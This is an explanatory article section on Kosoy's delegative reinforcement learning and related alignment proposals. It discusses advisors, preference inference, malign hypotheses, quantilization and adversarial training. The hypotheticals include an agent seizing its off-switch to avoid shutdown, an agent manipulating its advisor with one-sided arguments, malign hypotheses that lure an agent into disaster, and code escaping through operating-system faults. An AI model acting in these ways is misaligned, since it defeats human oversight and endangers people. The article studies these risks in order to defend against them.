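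## Arguments over the human advisor and the agent's prior

Kosoy's DRL theorem requires an advisor who never takes a fatal action and a list of hypotheses that contains the truth. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether a real person and a real computer could meet these requirements.

### What the advisor has to understand

A commenter under the 2018 version of Kosoy's research agenda asked why anyone should assume such an advisor exists. Whether an action is catastrophic can depend on what the agent is doing and why, so the advisor would have to understand much of the agent's decision-making, including its model of the world. The commenter wondered whether Kosoy was counting on very transparent AI or on building up the advisor's abilities in stages.

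Kosoy answered that people may well act sanely when left to themselves, but not when they take over from an AI in the middle of a task. Even an agent that behaved exactly like the advisor would leave no record of its reasons, so the advisor could see what the agent had done but not what it had planned to do next.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposed a diary in which the advisor writes down as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so the agent's hypotheses predict what the advisor would do given the diary's contents. If the advisor never continues a complicated plan without a written explanation, the agent can't either, so it has to write the explanation itself. The designer would need to tell the agent how the diary works and that writing in it has no side effects. Kosoy hoped to analyze this formally but did not do so in the thread.

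The commenter then described an agent building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who doesn't know how reactors work. The agent could write its plan in the diary, but to the commenter this seemed equivalent to transparency. Kosoy largely agreed, but saw an advantage in not needing a separate technique to add transparency. The agent won't build a reactor without an explanation because the advisor wouldn't.

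Suppose the reaction is already running, and someone must open one of two valves within a minute. One valve cools the vessel, the other bursts it, and doing nothing lets it overheat. An advisor who hasn't followed the plan opens the wrong valve half the time, so this advisor isn't sane in that state and the theorem doesn't apply. The diary helps only if it stops the agent from starting the reaction, which means the agent must give up every plan that it can't explain to the advisor.

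Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later put a harder case to Kosoy. In it, an agent with the goal of making paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a robot that copies itself and turns everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor would not build a gadget they didn't understand. The agent's explanation must also be one that the advisor could have written, which gives some protection against manipulation. Kosoy conceded that this is not enough, because the agent could give every argument for its plan and none against it, and was looking for a stronger defence based on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge.

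Shah also asked whether DRL is any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less a way to get the same review with fewer questions, as long as the reviewer is conservative. On this account, delegation doesn't make up for an advisor's poor judgment.

The advisor must also be able to take the same actions as the agent. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) illustrates this with a shared keyboard, on which a person can press any key the AI can. A robot and a person cooking together fit the model less easily, because one moves a robot arm and the other a human arm, and both act at once.

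### Mistakes that the hypotheses leave out

DIRL depends more on the advisor than DRL does, because the advisor's choices are the DIRL agent's only evidence about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that one can infer little from such evidence alone. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the "planner" $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every state, and has to work out $p$ and $R$.

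Any reward function at all is compatible with the policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. The usual response is to prefer simple explanations, but some absurd ones are very simple:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always follows $\pi$, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |
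| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |

Each row needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few extra instructions. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases reproduces $\pi$ too, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it takes a longer program. Moreover, anyone who has a sensible account can reverse both the goal and the planner at the cost of two minus signs. The result is a person who wants the opposite of everything they appear to want and is extremely bad at getting it. (These claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, and the paper calls its propositions semi-formal.)

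For any policy an agent might follow, some reward function that observation alone can't exclude gives that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret. The agent therefore needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which link behaviour to goals and cannot come from observing behaviour.

DIRL includes such an assumption, since its advisor's most likely action is always optimal. This excludes the perverse person with the reversed goal. But it also excludes some ordinary people. Suppose an advisor wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette on 70% of occasions. The agent considers two goals, smoking and giving up, and expects an advisor with either goal to act on it 70% of the time. After 20 occasions and 14 cigarettes, the odds are

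$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{14-6}\approx 880$$

to 1 that the advisor wants to smoke. Further delegations make the agent even surer of the wrong goal.

A third hypothesis, in which the advisor wants to give up but yields to temptation 70% of the time, would fit these choices exactly as well as the goal of smoking, so the agent could never distinguish the two just by watching whether the advisor smokes. The DIRL theorem excludes this hypothesis because the advisor's most frequent action would not be optimal. A DRL agent avoids the problem because it observes its reward, but somebody has to define a reward that scores smoking correctly.

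Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues against Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour can reveal goals. The proposal scores each candidate goal by roughly the length of the shortest program that achieves that goal at least as well as the observed policy does, minus the length of the goal's description. Suppose a chess program is a million bits long, no shorter program plays as well, and the goal of winning takes 1,000 bits to state. Winning then scores 999,000. The goal of making exactly the moves that this program makes takes about a million bits to state, so it scores about zero. The goal of losing scores below zero, because a trivial program loses at least as well as this one.

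This removes the absurd explanations, but only by assuming that the observed behaviour is an attempt to maximize something, which looks like a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The mathematics is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour nearly determines its goal, later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, and hoped that another version might hold. For non-ideal agents such as people, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the AI's gains from pursuing it more effectively.

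Both sides draw on the observation that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational and often change it once they notice. Kosoy takes this to suggest that mistakes come from limited knowledge, limited thinking time or noise, and are not part of what people want. Because people agree about each other's irrationality, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which designers could try to build into an AI. In the smoking example, the advisor's regret the next morning would be useful evidence only for an agent that already assumes regret reveals a mistake.

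### Hypotheses that predict well until they do harm

Shah doubted that a capable AI would cause a catastrophe through ignorance, and worried more about one that intends harm. Kosoy replied that most intentional harm is also ignorance from a suitable point of view. The two examples are malign hypotheses and corrupt states, where an agent that takes control of its own reward may simply not know in which states its reward is reliable.

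A rich list of hypotheses may include a program that contains a reasoning agent with aims of its own. Such a program can predict correctly for years and then make one false prediction that leads the learner into disaster. In a version from Paul Christiano, the hypothesis is that the learner lives in a simulation, whose operators can match the real world exactly until they choose to stop.

Kosoy claims that a delegating agent survives the moment when a malign hypothesis first makes a different prediction from the true one. Suppose an agent runs a power station and gives 95% probability to a malign hypothesis and 5% to the true one. The two make the same predictions for a million steps, so their probabilities don't change. Then the malign hypothesis predicts that flipping a certain switch is harmless and very profitable, when in fact it would destroy the station.

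An ordinary agent that maximizes expected reward may well flip the switch. A DRL agent that samples the malign hypothesis also plans to flip it, but first checks the plan against its other live hypotheses. Under the true hypothesis, a sane advisor never flips the switch, so the agent delegates the decision to the advisor, who leaves the switch alone. If the malign hypothesis gave the advisor a 50% chance of flipping it, this observation halves the odds of that hypothesis. After ten such observations, its probability is below 2%, and the agent has still not flipped the switch.

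The number of questions can be much larger. To count as an account of a sane advisor, the malign hypothesis must give flipping the switch a probability above $\epsilon$, but only just above it. With $\epsilon=0.01$, each refusal reduces the odds by only about 1%, and it takes about 750 delegations to bring the malign hypothesis below 1%. Other malign hypotheses may turn at other times, and each can force another round of questions. (These figures follow from the definitions in Kosoy's 2019 paper by direct calculation.)

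The threshold $\eta$, below which the agent discards a hypothesis, is a greater danger. If $\eta$ were 10%, the agent in this example would have discarded the true hypothesis at the start, and nothing would have blocked the switch. A designer who wants protection from malign hypotheses must set the threshold below the probability of the true hypothesis without knowing that probability, and a lower threshold allows more delegations.

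Kosoy made an exception for attacks that bypass the agent's intended outputs. For example, a program might exploit a fault in the operating system and send messages over the internet while the agent is still computing. The agent never chooses this as an action, so it has no chance to delegate. Kosoy has suggested running the agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

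### When the truth is not on the list

The protection disappears if the true hypothesis was never on the list. The malign hypothesis may then be the best predictor left, with no other remaining hypothesis to contradict it about the switch. No realistic list can contain an exact model of the world because, as Byrnes points out, the world includes the computer that runs the agent, so the model would have to contain itself.

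Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a response to this problem. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, as in their 2025 paper on robust decisions. Convex means that any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of binary digits in which every odd digit is 0. The hypothesis contains all distributions that fit this rule and does not restrict the even digits, which may follow a pattern too complicated for any computer. A hypothesis can therefore be true even if it leaves most of the world undescribed. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. A picnic worth 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain has a worst-case value of 0.4, so the agent prefers to stay at home if that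 is worth 0.5.

Byrnes preferred an approach resembling a prediction market, in which each hypothesis is like a trader who bets only on the topics that hypothesis covers. He also worried that infra-Bayesianism might take too much computation. Kosoy answered that the market approach applies only to passive forecasting, not to an agent that acts, and saw no reason to think infra-Bayesianism was harder to compute.

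According to a remark in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of brief notes, a learning algorithm with enough computing power might be able to represent a human mind accurately while the world as a whole is still far too complex to represent. This may be relevant to delegation because the check in DRL depends only on what each hypothesis predicts about the advisor. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could in principle describe the advisor well and leave much of the environment unspecified, so the check would still work without an exact model of the world. Kosoy does not seem to have proved a theorem of this kind.

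Even a complete list of hypotheses would be hard to compute with. There are more than $10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and a DRL agent would have to update its belief in each hypothesis it hasn't ruled out on every step. Planning is also hard. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the known efficient methods assume an environment without traps. With traps, even approximating the policy with the highest expected value is NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. DRL avoids that calculation by planning for one sampled hypothesis at a time, but it still needs the list.

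Shah doubted that future systems would use an explicit prior. Kosoy replied that this makes no difference, because "prior" here means whatever probability distribution gives the best regret bound for the algorithm. By this definition, even a neural network may have a prior that nobody knows how to write down. The definition is reasonable for judging an algorithm's performance, but an implicit prior doesn't provide the disagreement between hypotheses that triggers delegation.

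Shah also suspected that a realistic prior would contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any AI powerful enough to matter must model people anyway, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. This answer addresses the difficulty of building the model, but the agent must also keep the correct hypothesis about the advisor above its threshold.

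### An agent that should not make things worse

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a variant that does not assume a perfectly safe advisor. It aims to satisfy what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle, that the AI should not make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Given those beliefs, the user has no reason to delay running the AI to look for a better design.

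In the variant Byrnes describes, the user and the AI share a keyboard while the user works on a difficult task. From time to time, the user estimates how the task would go without further help from the AI. For the next hour, the user might give a 0.01% chance of success, a 0.01% chance of failure and a 99.98% chance of still working, with similar figures for the next day and the next month. At first the AI mostly delegates to the user, and it learns what the user tends to do in each situation and how the user's estimate changes afterwards. Eventually the AI may predict better than the user which actions the user will be glad of.

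The AI would be dangerous if it simply chose whatever leads to the most optimistic later estimate. Suppose the user once plays Russian roulette during a delegation and survives. An agent that relied on DRL's assumption that every action a sane advisor might take is safe could then play again and again. The variant uses quantilization instead. The AI draws, say, five courses of action for the next hour from its model of the user and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. If the user's own behaviour has a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the best of five has at most a 5% chance, even if the AI mistakes the disaster for a very good outcome.

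The AI then has to decide whether the gain is worth the risk. Suppose the user would succeed half the time alone, and an hour of the AI's work carries at most a 5% risk of disaster. If that hour would raise the chance of success to 60% when no disaster occurs, the overall chance is at least $0.95\times0.60=57\%$, so the AI should take over. If it would raise the chance only to 52%, the lower bound is 49.4%, which is worse than the user's 50%, so the AI should delegate. The AI repeats this comparison after each hour.

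A 5% risk in each of 20 hours leaves only a 36% chance of survival. The user's timeline keeps such repeated risks from defeating the safeguard because it is an estimate of the chance of eventual success that accounts for the dangers still to come. The AI takes over for an hour only if that chance goes up.

In this variant, the user doesn't have to avoid every trap but must judge short-term dangers accurately. If the user reports a 1% risk and the true figure is 10%, the best of five can carry a risk of up to 41%. Errors in the AI's model of the user also matter, as Cohen and colleagues warned about learned imitations in general. Taking the best of five moves the AI away from its model by up to about 0.8 nats an hour, so after 25 hours the total could reach the 20 nats that were enough for their language model to learn to say nothing. However, the user reports a new timeline as the work goes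 on, which is a safeguard their agent lacked.

In the comments on Byrnes's review, one commenter described Kosoy's programme as an attempt to solve the whole problem for people with many convenient properties and then remove those properties one by one. Kosoy agreed and gave the example of the progression from DIRL to DRL to the timeline-driven variant, each of which assumes less about the person than the one before.

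### Byrnes's doubts about the programme

Byrnes marked his confidence in the review as low and called Kosoy's work valuable. His main doubt was about how a regret bound is supposed to make an AI safe. For example, a proof in Kosoy's style could address the worry that an AI will seize control of its own off-switch without mentioning off-switches. It would show that the AI scores well on its objective, and since seizing the switch would score badly, the AI won't do it. Byrnes could not find an error in this argument, but it seemed too easy to him, as if the hard part were hidden somewhere.

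Kosoy compared the method to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack without listing them. The proof depends on assumptions, and finding a protocol that has such a proof takes a lot of work. The comparison is logically fair, but Kosoy says cryptographers have strong confidence in their main assumptions, and the assumptions about the advisor and the prior have no comparable record.

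Byrnes's more specific objection is about where a good prior comes from. Suppose the timeline-driven AI is helping someone who is about to type a new idea into an essay. To predict how the idea will turn out better than the writer can, the AI must already have had the idea and worked through its consequences. Byrnes doubts that it could do this by updating probabilities over a list of hypotheses. He compares inventing concepts to winning a video game, where there are many possible moves, most of them prove good or bad only in hindsight, and the player has to try things and learn which strategies work. In his view, the AI would need to apply reinforcement learning to its own thoughts.

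Such a process would set itself subgoals and make plans. An AI trying to understand lenses might decide to study a branch of mathematics first. By the same reasoning, it might decide that it would understand more if nobody could switch it off. Byrnes therefore thinks that building the prior is nearly as hard as the whole safety problem, and that no regret bound will be available until someone has solved it. Delegation doesn't help at this stage, because it limits the AI's outputs to what a person might do but doesn't limit how the AI comes to understand the world.

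Kosoy agreed that an AI must learn how to think, and was already trying to formalize this as an agent that can run programs and observe the results, as well as act on the world. Kosoy didn't accept that this invalidates the approach, and denied assuming any particular class of algorithms, since many kinds of algorithm could meet a regret bound. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops the idea as metacognitive agents. It assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, but acknowledges that some programs probably can do such harm, for example by exploiting a hardware fault. If a computation can be a trap, the agent would need advice about what to compute, and a human advisor could hardly check millions of programs.

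### Training on imagined catastrophes

Christiano proposed a different way to avoid fatal errors in 2016. His agent learns over a series of episodes, and there is no time for anyone to help it during an episode. Before each one, it can practise on simulated situations, and a judge labels the resulting records as catastrophic or not. A record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The method has failed if even one catastrophe occurs in a real episode.

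With unlimited computing power, the designer could search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add a record of that catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. This is infeasible in practice because even with only two possible observations per step, an episode of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ sequences of observations. Christiano therefore suggested a second agent, the adversary, that plays the part of the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. The two agents play a fixed number of games before each real episode. If the adversary provokes a catastrophe, the first agent trains on that game and the count starts again.

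This would work in the example with the swapped actions only if the judge knew which action is fatal, so the method needs the same human knowledge as delegation. Its advantage is that the judge can take time over each record and can review dangerous situations without anyone entering them. Its weakness is that the adversary has to generate the situations first, whereas a delegating agent consults its advisor about situations that really occur. The method of Reddy and colleagues, in which people judge imagined behaviour, has the same weakness.

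The judge in Christiano's proposal could also miss a catastrophe, because a powerful AI could cause one through actions that look harmless to a person, like the paperclip gadget in Shah's example. Christiano therefore wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained. He thought adversarial training had serious problems and would not be enough by itself, though it could be combined with other methods. A commenter pointed out that the framework assumes some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. No such policy exists if the environment can produce any observation and the judge looks only at observations, because some environments would then produce observations that look catastrophic whatever the agent does.

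### Delegation in Kosoy's later work

Delegation has become less prominent in Kosoy's research. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several ways to deal with traps, and none of them involves an advisor who takes over. In the one closest to delegation, the agent starts with actions the designer knows to be safe and uses them to discover further safe actions.

Kosoy's main proposal for aligning an AI is now Physicalist Superimitation, which is still informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify the agents in it, work out which of them is its user, and infer what the user wants from the user's behaviour before the AI began to influence it. It would then choose the policy that best serves those wishes on average over the hypotheses. Kosoy sees it as an advantage that humans don't have to understand the AI's plans, whereas the diary allowed only plans that the advisor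 could follow. The proposal also handles malign hypotheses differently, by relying on a conjecture that an AI and a user with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar beliefs. If the conjecture holds, the AI would not accept a simulation hypothesis that the user would reject.

In an undated *Shortform* note, Kosoy suggests that a full superintelligence may be easier to align, by this or a similar method, than a system deliberately kept narrow in its abilities. Kosoy's more recent papers are about online learning, including a setting where the learner can give several answers at once.

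The 2023 agenda still gives the Hippocratic principle a small role, as Kosoy's example of a weak version of corrigibility that might be feasible. Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Kosoy is pessimistic about it in general and considers it an unnatural concept that is hard to define.
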